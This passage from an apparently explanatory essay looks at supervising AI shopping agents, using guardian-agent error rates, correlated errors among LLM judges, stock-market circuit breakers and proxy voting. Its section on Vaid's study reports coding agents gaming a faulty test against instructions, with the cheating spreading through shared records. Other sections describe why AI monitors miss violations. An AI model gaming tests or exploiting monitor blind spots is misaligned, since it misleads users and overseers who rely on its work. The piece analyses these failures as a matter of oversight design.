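| It sends the plumber's invoice | Yes, if the rule lists the only items it may send | Probably, if it sees the message |
| The policy excludes burst pipes | Only if policies have a standard field for this | Probably, if it reads the whole policy |
| A rejected quote was better value | Only if someone has defined "better" | Possibly, if it sees all the quotes |

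A model can detect a problem that nobody foresaw, such as a clause on "gradual seepage" that would have excluded the woman's last claim. But it may give different answers on different days, and an insurer's sales text can influence it, as it can the shopping agent. A fixed rule has neither weakness, so it makes sense to use a rule wherever one will do and a model for the part that needs judgement, which is where she lost her $290.

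### Twenty-two false alarms for each real one

Suppose 1 in 1,000 transactions is harmful. A guardian catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, which sounds like a good record. In 100,000 transactions it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| All | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

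Only about 4% of the alarms are real. Someone whose agent made ten purchases a week would get about ten false alarms a year and a real one about every two years. She might stop reading the alarms before a real one came.

The guardian could still be worth having for large purchases. If each harmful transaction costs $290 and each alarm takes a minute to check, people would spend about 35 hours checking the 2,088 alarms and save $26,100, or $750 an hour. For groceries, where a bad purchase might cost $3, the same work would save less than $8 an hour. Both figures assume that people don't become less careful as they work through the alarms.

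Making the guardian better at spotting harm would hardly change the share of its alarms that are real. If it caught all 100 harmful transactions, that share would still be less than 5%. For half of its alarms to be real, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09%. It would be more practical for the guardian to do a quick check after each alarm before disturbing anyone, such as asking the insurer whether the policy covers burst pipes or getting one more quote. If this check dismissed 95% of the false alarms and none of the real ones, nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real.

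The result also depends heavily on how common the harm is. In Maier and colleagues' flight experiments, even the most resistant model recommended the sponsored option 17% of the time. If 17% of transactions were harmful, 90% of the same guardian's alarms would be correct. So a guardian's alarms deserve more attention when the agent's provider earns commissions. But the guardian might catch far fewer than 90% of steered purchases, because these usually look sensible.

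### Two guardians with the same blind spot

The guardian in the example lets ten harmful transactions through. The woman could add a second guardian that also misses 10% of harmful transactions. If the two make their mistakes independently, only 10% of 10%, or 1%, of harmful transactions will get past both.

But if the first guardian missed the burst-pipe exclusion because it was on page 40 under a misleading heading, the second may miss it for the same reason. If the second misses 60% of what the first missed, together they miss 6% of harmful transactions. The second guardian then catches four more harmful transactions in every 100,000 transactions, instead of the nine it would catch if the two guardians' errors were independent, and it could add as many as 1,998 false alarms.

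Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this kind of overlap. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. There were 1,000 pairs of sentences, and Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. With nine judges and a measured φ of 0.39, n is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

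The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in about 9% of cases. More sophisticated weighting of the votes hardly helped. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people didn't share. But Kohli found nearly the same number of effective votes in three other tests, including one on which the panel was about 93% accurate.

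These correlations give a rough check on the 6% figure. For two guardians that each miss 10%, the chance that both miss is 0.1² + φ × 0.1 × 0.9. That is about 4.5% with Kohli's average correlation and about 6.4% for the most closely correlated pair of models. So 6% is pessimistic but plausible, if errors are about as correlated on insurance policies as on sentence puzzles.

Other tests also found that models' errors are correlated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) asked fifteen models multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average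 correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters.

Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% that random guessing would have produced. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Two stronger guardians would make fewer mistakes, but they would probably share a larger proportion of them.

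Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models' answers. A judge overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated models more accurate than itself. A cheap guardian watching an expensive agent could therefore block good purchases as well as approve bad ones.

Adding a different kind of check should help more than adding another model. A consumer association with records of 10,000 renewals could compare the price of each new policy with what similar households paid. That comparison doesn't require reading the policy, so a misleading heading on page 40 wouldn't affect it. It would make a cheap policy with terrible cover look like a bargain, but a model that read the policy might notice the poor cover.

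### Do AI judges favour their own kind?

A guardian might also be more lenient towards an agent built on the same model. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of open models. Each family judged pairs of answers from all the others and from a different-sized model in its own family, so no model judged its own answers. Because some families write better answers than others, the study took one family's answers at a time and compared its own judge's verdicts with those of the other three. In all four cases the family's own judge was more favourable, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since the judges found text from their own family easier to predict.

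Hiding who wrote an answer may not help much. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that removing the models' names eliminated only about 8% of the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that written marking criteria don't remove the bias either, and that on two of its benchmarks the bias grew with the length of the answer.

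Other researchers think much of this favouritism is only apparent. A judge that can't tell which of two answers is right has to guess, and will sometimes pick its own wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known experiments and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured bias to this uncertainty. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models assess choices from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. Without labels, the models showed no preference for their own choices, but labelling a choice as the judge's own raised its score, whether or not the label was true.

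The bias is probably real but smaller than early studies suggested, and it seems to depend on style and labels. A designer can reduce the influence of both by withholding the name of the shopping agent's model, which the guardian doesn't need, and by giving the guardian the policies without the agent's fluent explanation of its choice.

The order of the options may matter more. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges changed their verdict 55% of the time, mostly because they tended to pick whichever came first. These were older open models judging open-ended answers, many of them close in quality, so a current model that compares two insurance policies should do better. Still, the guardian can easily make each comparison in both orders and refer the case to a person if the verdicts differ. The shopping agents in the Magentic Marketplace also favoured the first offer,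 so a guardian that saw the quotes in the same order might approve that mistake.

### Supervised agents can still misbehave

None of these studies tested whether supervision leaves consumers better off. The closest evidence comes from programming. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) gave agents coding problems in which one test was faulty. Agents could pass that test only by writing code that gamed it, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

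In one experiment, an AI reviewer read agents' code and decided whether to accept it. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so models can be very good at spotting violations of a written rule. But of 172 agents who then saw a cheat in their team's shared record, 59 cheated too, although the record nearly always showed that the reviewer had rejected it. The reviewer was still useful to the user, because a rejected cheat does no damage if the rejection blocks it.

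Cheating spreads much faster when it has been approved. With one of OpenAI's models, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% did when the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. When a note said that an audit had later reversed the acceptance, 68% still copied the cheat, compared with 96% without the note. A guardian's rare mistakes could therefore cause harm beyond the bad purchases it lets through. Suppose a provider's shopping agents can look up which past purchases succeeded. If the guardian once approved an insurance policy without burst-pipe cover, other agents might treat such policies as acceptable, and a correction a month later would only partly undo this.

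Warnings helped if they came early. When nobody objected, one cheating agent led 61 of 80 others to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings. But once the cheat had been accepted into the record, most agents cheated despite a warning. A guardian should probably announce a rule before the agents start work, and keep rejected attempts out of any record the agents share.

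The choice of model mattered most. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and notes that another study found an earlier Claude model more willing to copy cheats than an OpenAI model. Cheating doesn't always spread. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often shopping agents would behave this way.

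### Who checks the guardian?

Gartner's analysts accept that guardians need supervision too. They recommend monitoring them in real time and keeping timestamped logs that nobody can alter, as IT Brew reports.

They also want the guardian to be neutral between the companies that supply agents, but the way the market is developing makes this difficult. Microsoft, for example, sells both AI agents and the tools that monitor them. *Microsoft warns customers not to trust the AI it sells* (Neely, 2026) quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that the supply of intelligence should be separate from the authority over it. Neely, a consultant, points out that Microsoft profits from the fear such warnings create, but he still takes them seriously because companies rarely criticize a product they have invested billions in.

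The woman's guardian could lack independence in two ways. If Meta supplied a guardian to check Muse, it could run on another company's model and make quite different mistakes, but Meta would have no reason to program it to object to insurers that pay Meta a fee. A consumer association would have no financial interest in the fee, but if its guardian ran on the same model as Muse, it might overlook the same clauses. She needs a guardian that is independent in both ways, and the association would also have to avoid depending on a single supplier.

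The log should go to someone other than the provider and should include the losing quotes and any overridden alarms. But a log shows only what the guardian and the other agents did. Microsoft's head of security, Hayete Gallot, concedes that watching what an agent does doesn't explain why it did it, according to Radar Digital.

Auditors would learn little by rereading a random sample of approved purchases. In the earlier example, 10 of 97,912 approvals were harmful, so a sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none. They would learn much more by planting 200 purchases they know are bad, such as policies with a hidden exclusion, among ordinary ones. A guardian that misses 10% would let about 20 through, and the auditors could estimate its miss rate to within roughly four percentage points. They could measure false alarms with ordinary purchases. Planted purchases test only for harms the auditors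 have thought of, so the auditors would also need customers' complaints.

A supplier could also promise to pay for what its guardian misses. At $290 for each of the ten missed transactions, this would cost the supplier $2,900 per 100,000 transactions, or about three cents per transaction. A consumer service could afford that, so a supplier's refusal would suggest that its real miss rate is higher than it claims. But a supplier that paid only for misses would flag far too many purchases, so the contract would have to charge it for false alarms too.

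## What do trading halts show about stopping fast machines in time?

A guardian agent judges one purchase at a time. If a faulty update made ten million shopping agents stop checking for burst-pipe cover, it would be better to stop them all and read the policies afterwards. Since 1988, stock exchanges have had circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast. Their record is mixed, and the failures are at least as useful here as the successes.

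### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

On 6 May 2010 a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company left the selling to a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or speed. This account comes from a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), quoted at length in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

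The program's weakness was that it based its selling rate on trading volume. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 9,000 in the next. High volume usually means that there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon it didn't. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms that use software to buy and sell within fractions of a second and try to hold very little at any time. When they had bought as much as they wanted, they began selling to each other. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 p.m., they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's total volume, but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. These trades all counted as volume, so the program sold faster.

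By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts. Fewer than 1,050 unfilled buy orders were left, less than 1% of the number that morning.

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts, 16 of which they classed as high-frequency traders. On the day of the crash and the three days before it, those 16 together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. They also adjusted their holdings to price changes in the same way during the crash as before it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to catch dangerous software by looking for unusual behaviour. The selling program and the fast traders had different instructions, and each apparently worked as designed, whereas Hadfield and Koh cite the crash as a warning about copies of one AI agent all making the same mistake at once.

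Other people may have contributed to the crash. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, a London trader, pleaded guilty to US charges that included placing large E-mini orders he meant to cancel, some on the day of the crash.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in E-minis for five seconds. Its software does this when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise push the price too far, which for the E-mini meant more than six index points. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened trading with an auction, as it does every morning. Prices steadied, and the E-mini soon began to recover.

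CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to supply the missing orders. The company has an interest in that explanation, and a single event can't show what would have happened without the pause, but the timing supports it. Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is going on, though it is a long time for trading software, and the auction brought all the waiting orders together at one price. A halt can therefore help even if no human makes a decision during it.

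But the pause covered only futures. According to CME Group, the New York Stock Exchange separately paused its own trading in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture, and orders for these shares went to venues that were still open and possibly had fewer buyers. At 2:47:54 somebody sold shares of Accenture, a large consulting company, for one cent each.

More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many came from ordinary customers, including some who had left stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once a share falls to a certain price. A stop-loss order is a kind of mandate for someone who isn't watching the market. The software did exactly what these customers had asked, and some sold shares in sound companies for almost nothing. They could have protected themselves by also setting a minimum price, but few people expect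 to need one. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

The exchanges then cancelled the trades that were more than 60% off. They chose that cut-off only after the crash, and a customer who had sold at a 59% loss got nothing back. Cancellation also hurts the people on the other side of the trade. Suppose a trader bought a $40 share for $10 and sold it five minutes later for $39. If the exchange cancels only her purchase, she owes a share she doesn't have. Traders who fear this may stay away just when a falling market needs buyers. That is a good reason to set the rules in advance, as CME Group urged.

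### Barriers at several levels

Regulators and exchanges in the United States and the EU now use several barriers, some of which predate the crash.

| Barrier | What sets it off | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits at the broker | An order that is too large, badly priced or beyond the customer's credit | The broker's software rejects it |
| Kill switch at the trading firm (EU) | An emergency | The firm cancels all its waiting orders |
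| Price bands on single shares (US) | A price that stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | Trading in that share pauses for five minutes |
| Market-wide halts (US) | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | All share trading stops for 15 minutes at 7% and again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20% |
| Cancellation | A trade far from the recent price | The exchange undoes the trade |

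According to *Measures to Address Market Volatility*, a guide for US investors, the bands are set at a percentage above and below the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the figure is 5%, and it doubles near the end of the day. No trade can take place outside the band, so nobody should be able to sell Accenture for a cent again. But if a share falls slowly, its band falls too, and the share can lose a third of its value in a day without a pause.

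The SEC adopted the rule on pre-trade limits, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name with no checks. A broker must now block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like mistakes. It must control these limits itself, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

In the EU, firms that trade by algorithm have had to maintain a kill switch since January 2018. It must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at every venue immediately, but it can't undo a trade. A similar switch for the woman's shopping agent could stop it from contacting the last nine insurers on its list, but the eleven it had already contacted would still know about her burst pipe.

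### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. A technician had installed new software on only seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and a new type of order switched it back on. The function kept sending orders without registering that the market had already filled them. According to the SEC, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

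Each of these orders was valid on its own, and an exchange could not tell that Knight didn't want it. Price halts didn't help much either. At the time, a stock's price had to move 10% within five minutes to trigger a halt, and only 37 of the 154 stocks moved by more than 10% at all.

Knight had the information to stop the trading itself. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the software that sent the orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which then began to send bad orders too. An automatic block at $2 million would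 not have required staff to diagnose the fault, which people under pressure can easily get wrong.

Firms have to apply limits of this kind themselves because nobody outside can see a firm's total position or knows what it intended. The same is true of a company that runs shopping agents. Under AP2, the insurer and the payment firm each check one purchase against one customer's limits, so a thousand bad policies would each pass. The agent's provider could notice that far more customers than usual were losing their burst-pipe cover, and its software could stop all home insurance purchases until someone found out why.

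Stopping faulty agents quickly could save customers a lot of money. Suppose a provider has ten million users who each renew a home insurance policy once a year, or about 19 renewals a minute, and a faulty update costs each renewing customer $290. If the provider takes three days to notice, about 82,000 people lose a total of $24 million. An automatic limit that stopped the agents after 45 minutes would reduce this to about 860 people and $250,000. The provider could get much the same protection without halting anyone else's purchases by giving the update to only 1% of its users for the first three days.

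But Knight had a stronger reason to be careful than a provider of shopping agents would have, because its own money was at risk. The exchanges cancelled its trades in only six stocks. Under the rules they had adopted after the Flash Crash, when an error affected as many stocks as Knight's did, they could cancel trades only where the price was at least 30% off. Knight needed a $400 million rescue within days, a far larger sum than the $12 million penalty the SEC later imposed. When a shopping agent makes a similar mistake, its users lose the money. A provider may therefore put off building such limits until a law like Rule 15c3-5 requires them.

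### Do halts calm a market?

The exchanges' *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes repeated changes to the thresholds for market-wide halts. In 1988 the first threshold was a 250-point fall in the Dow Jones index, which was then about 12%. The exchanges had raised it to 350 points by October 1997, but share prices had risen so much that this was a fall of only 4.5%. The Dow had fallen by at least that percentage on eleven earlier days since 1945. On 27 October the market reached the 350-point threshold and trading halted for 30 minutes. Twenty-four minutes after reopening, the market reached the next threshold, a 550-point fall, and closed for the day.

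The SEC's staff concluded that the thresholds were far too low. They were also so close together that people may have sold after the first halt because they could see that the market might soon close. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%, but the Dow later fell about 9% in the Flash Crash without setting off a halt. The present thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20% are a compromise.

China repeated the mistake of 1997 in January 2016, when it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the rule's first day, and again on 7 January, the market fell 5%, halted, reopened and reached the 7% limit within minutes. The authorities suspended the rule that evening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts delayed the market's adjustment to new prices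 and contributed to volatility.

Economists call the suspected cause the magnet effect. An investor who has to repay a loan tomorrow can't sell during a halt, so she has more reason to sell now as the market nears the threshold. Her sale moves the market closer to the threshold, which gives the next investor an even stronger reason to sell. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, compared a model market with a circuit breaker to one without. The breaker generally lowered prices, and prices swung more and more as they neared the threshold.

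They then looked at E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, price swings grew at an accelerating rate, further falls became more likely and trading increased, according to Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because bad news could produce much the same pattern without any circuit breaker. Chen and colleagues point out that a circuit breaker in the model can leave investors better or worse off overall, so the theory doesn't imply that all halts are harmful.

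Trading halts and price limits may also strengthen each other's pull on prices. For a small group of stocks, *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that the pull of a stock's own price ceiling became up to six times as strong when a market-wide halt was near.

Halting one share can also make it harder to price another. On 24 August 2015 the US price bands set off 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and normally trade close to what the basket is worth, because trading firms buy whichever of the two is cheaper. With some of the shares paused, the firms could no longer value the baskets reliably, and many pulled back from trading. Some funds then fell by more than 30%, far more than the shares they held, and their falls set off more pauses.

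The best evidence in favour of market-wide halts comes from March 2020, when fear of Covid-19 set off four in ten days, all at the 7% threshold. The MWCB Working Group reported that more than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time. It also found that every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt and that price swings then became smaller. It concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

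The group consisted of the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so the exchanges were assessing their own rule. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices usually swing most, and the swings might have subsided without a halt. The index fell further after every halt, to between 8% and 12% below the previous day's close. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the magnet theory, told Vereckey that he saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" before the halts and that the market would probably have been fine without them.

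The Working Group found no magnet effect. It points out that the S&P 500 fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and that after each halt prices settled at levels unrelated to the thresholds. But one day is very little evidence, and the theory is about how fast prices fall before a halt, not where they settle afterwards.

Halts probably help when buyers have disappeared temporarily, as in the E-mini in 2010. They do much less when the bad news is real, because it will still be true 15 minutes later. Prices fall the same way in both cases, so price alone is a poor trigger. Chen recommends looking for direct signs that trading has become disorderly. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests halting when volatility reaches a set level, which in theory reduces the side effects. But regulators also want rules simple enough for everyone to predict. Winkelmann (2025), which found that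 E-mini prices reached their new level late and then systematically overshot it, describes this as a trade-off.

### Making speed matter less

Some market designs slow every trade slightly to reduce the advantage of being fastest. IEX, a US stock exchange, sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds, about a third of a millisecond. The delay is too short for a human to react, but it gives the exchange time to update certain orders before a faster trader can exploit an out-of-date price.

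The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim explained in 2015 why such tiny intervals matter. Suppose ten equally fast firms follow a fund, and one has offered to sell shares in it at $100. News arrives that makes the shares worth $100.05. The seller rushes to cancel the offer while the other nine rush to accept it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the seller loses the race nine times out of ten. To cover these losses, it has to charge everyone a little more. Kirilenko and colleagues found a pattern in the E-mini that fits this theory. On the three days before the crash, the price rose in the second after high-frequency traders were net buyers.

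Firms can spend a great deal on this race without ending it. Budish and his co-authors studied brief price gaps between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index. The typical gap lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

They proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. If one firm is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than another, its speed matters only when news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second before an auction, or 0.1% of the time. Otherwise, the firms have to compete on price.

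Frequent auctions have not become the standard way to trade. Taiwan's stock exchange held an auction every five seconds until March 2020, then switched to continuous trading. Exchanges also make money from the race for speed by selling fast connections.

Batch auctions may suit shopping agents better than they suit stock exchanges. In the Magentic Marketplace, a business gained far more from answering first than it could have from making a better offer. The woman's agent could collect quotes until five o'clock, shuffle them and compare them all at once. An insurer would then gain nothing from answering in two seconds instead of two hours. A guardian agent, or the woman herself, would also have time to see the losing quotes. However, someone who needs a taxi can't wait until five. Sealed quotes also leave less room for bargaining, although a second round among the three best would restore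 some of it.

### What agent commerce has and lacks

A stock market can stop because it has several things that are easy to take for granted.

| What a halt relies on | Stock exchanges | Agent commerce |
|---|---|---|
| A price everyone sees | One current price for each share | Posted prices for many goods, but private quotes for insurance |
| Someone with the power to stop trading | Exchanges that follow common rules | Agent providers, payment firms and large platforms, each for its own part |
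| Clocks that agree | Rules that keep them within 50 milliseconds or less | Clocks that are good enough, but no shared record |
| Rules for reversal | Published in advance | Refunds and cooling-off periods, but nothing that recalls data |

Price bands could work for some goods. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used software to price the same textbook on flies. One program set its price slightly below the other's, while the other set its price about 27% above the first. Each kept raising its price in response until one copy cost more than $23 million. A band limiting price changes to 10% a day would have stopped this at the first step.

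But no band would have helped the woman who overpaid by $290. Her quote was private, and one bad purchase doesn't move a market price. A halt to protect people like her would need other triggers, such as a jump in complaints or refused payments, or one insurer suddenly winning half of an agent's business. These signs are slower and less exact than a share price, and somebody would have to collect them from companies that may not want to disclose them.

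The magnet effect could also appear in agent commerce. Insurers commonly stop selling new home policies when a hurricane approaches, so homeowners who expect this have a reason to buy early. Millions of agents following the same forecast could all buy within seconds, which might lead insurers to stop selling sooner.

A provider can switch off its own agents, a payment firm can refuse their payments and a large platform can shut them out. If only one of them acts, the agents may go elsewhere, as the orders for Accenture did. Even exchanges find it hard to coordinate a halt. In March 2020, CME did not receive the automatic signal that stopped the share markets. Its staff heard about each halt on a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand about a minute later. The MWCB Working Group estimates that about 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

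A targeted halt also requires knowing which agents to stop. Hadfield and Koh noted in 2025 that agents lacked the identity and registration systems that people and companies have. A payment firm that can't tell which agents received a faulty update has to stop all of them or none. Registration with the FTC, as in the AI AGENT Act, would at least link agents to a provider to call.

Agents take seconds or minutes to negotiate, so ordinary computer clocks are accurate enough to timestamp their actions. Combining the records is harder. The SEC and the CFTC needed almost five months to publish their full report on the Flash Crash, and the SEC later ordered the exchanges to build a common record of all orders. The woman's purchase leaves records with her provider, twenty insurers and a payment firm, and nobody is responsible for combining them.

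Consumers are in some ways better off than traders, because people in the EU can withdraw from most online contracts within 14 days without giving a reason. This works like a halt after the deal, and is long enough for a human to read the policy. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) goes further by proposing "rollbacks" that would void or undo what an agent has done. That could work for a payment, but not for the woman's claims history.

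In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) simulated how AI agents behave in markets under stress. They trained three kinds of trading agent on the hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. They rewarded one kind for steady returns, one for following recent trends and one for trading a lot, as a rough stand-in for manipulation. The trend-followers had the most frequent bad spells, though these were short, while the heavy traders had the fewest and longest.

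From this, Aldridge and colleagues suggest that halts on individual assets could help against herding, and note that cryptocurrency venues largely lack them. Against manipulators, they recommend closer surveillance. The distinction makes sense, since a brief panic may pass during a five-minute pause, but a manipulator can wait it out. However, they did not test a halt, and they trained each agent alone on past prices that it could not affect, so one agent's trades could not set off a rush by the others. The findings come from one training run per set-up and from inspecting charts by eye.

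Their price data include a single hour on 10 October 2025 when, with no such halts, all three currencies had their worst fall in two years, losing roughly 14%, 22% and 28% of their value. The data can't show whether a halt would have made the fall smaller or only postponed it.

### Who uses the time?

A fund manager can use a 15-minute halt to read the news, telephone clients and change orders, but an investor who is on a plane can do nothing with it. Her broker's software carries out her existing instructions when trading resumes. If the exchanges had halted all shares for 15 minutes during the Flash Crash, buyers might have returned and customers with stop-loss orders might have got better prices, but nobody would have asked those customers whether they still wanted to sell.

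The same would be true of a halt in the woman's renewal. If her provider stopped its agents on the last day of the month because of a suspected fault, the halt would protect her from a bad policy, but her old one would still expire at midnight. Someone with authority to act for her would have to ask her current insurer for another week of cover and agree on a price, which a circuit breaker can't do.

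## What does proxy voting show about handing decisions to specialists?

People have long let professionals act for them in their absence, and voting at company meetings is a well-documented example. Suppose the woman has $50,000 of retirement savings in a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The fund owns shares in about 500 companies, and each holds a yearly meeting where shareholders elect directors, give their opinion of executives' pay and vote on other proposals. The votes belong to the fund, so its manager casts them. This is called proxy voting because a shareholder authorises somebody else to vote at the meeting.

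Many fund managers in turn pay a proxy adviser, a firm that tells them how to vote the shares they manage for others. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis dominate the business. Measured by their clients' assets, ISS had 48% of the market and Glass Lewis 42% in 2021, and together they had about 97% by 2024, according to Banking Dive.

### Why nobody studies the whole ballot

BlackRock, the largest fund manager, voted on 154,000 proposals at 16,500 meetings in 2025. That is about nine per meeting, so the woman's 500 companies would give her roughly 4,500 proposals a year. She has $100 in a company that makes up 0.2% of the index, so a better board that raised its value by 1% would earn her $1. Her vote would also almost never change the result, so it is reasonable for her to ignore the ballot.

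Her fund's manager has far more votes but little more reason to research how to cast them. Suppose the fund holds 8% of a company worth $10 billion, and $50,000 of research would lead to a vote that raises the company's value by $10 million. The fund's investors gain $800,000, sixteen times the cost of the research. But if the manager charges a yearly fee of 0.05% of assets, it earns only $400 more a year. A rival index fund with the same shares gets the same increase and spends nothing, so the manager can't advertise better returns than its rival.

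In *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019), the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each spent less than 0.2% of their fee income on stewardship, which means voting and talking with companies about how they are run. BlackRock had 45 people doing this work, Vanguard had 21 and State Street had 12, and each firm held shares in more than 10,000 companies.

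Low spending doesn't prove that these managers vote badly. Many proposals are routine, and a manager can write one policy and apply it to thousands of companies. BlackRock also spoke with 1,800 companies in 2025. But even in a team of 100, each person would have to decide about six proposals every working day to cover 154,000 in a year.

A proxy adviser makes studying the ballot cheaper because it can research a proposal once and sell the result to hundreds of clients. But it owns no shares, so a bad recommendation hurts its business only if its clients notice. Clients who have little reason to study the ballot have little reason to check the advice either.

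### How a duty created a market

In 1988 the US Labor Department told pension managers that voting shares was part of their fiduciary duty. In 2003 an SEC rule extended the idea to the fund managers and other investment advisers the agency regulates. The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* restates the rule's requirement that an adviser voting for clients adopt policies reasonably designed to ensure that it votes in their best interests. The adviser must also keep records so that the SEC can check its compliance.

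The SEC worried about conflicts of interest. A bank that manages funds may also lend to a company in which those funds hold shares, which gives the bank a reason to please that company's executives. The SEC accepted that a manager could deal with such a conflict by following a predetermined policy based on an independent third party's recommendations. Its staff confirmed this approach in letters to two proxy advisers in 2004 but later withdrew both letters.

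In a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's investment management division, said managers had come to treat using a proxy adviser as a "de facto regulatory safe harbor" and the cheapest way to vote on everything. The SEC's proxy voting rule had never required them to vote on everything. In 2003 the SEC wrote that not voting could be better for a client if the vote would cost more than it was worth. But Daly believes many managers who run funds by formula keep voting because it seems safer than stopping.

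Daly wants managers to depend less on proxy advisers, and he gave the speech a few weeks after President Trump signed an order attacking them, so he is not a neutral source on this history. But he also blames his own agency, and his account fits the managers' incentives. A manager who follows a well-known adviser can show an inspector a policy, a procedure for conflicts of interest and a complete voting record, even if nobody at the firm has thought about any of the votes.

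### How many votes does a recommendation move?

In uncontested elections in 2026, directors whom ISS opposed received 12.6 percentage points less support than directors it favoured, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Staying Alive*. The gap had been 13.3 points a year earlier. The gap doesn't measure ISS's influence, because ISS may oppose directors whom shareholders dislike anyway.

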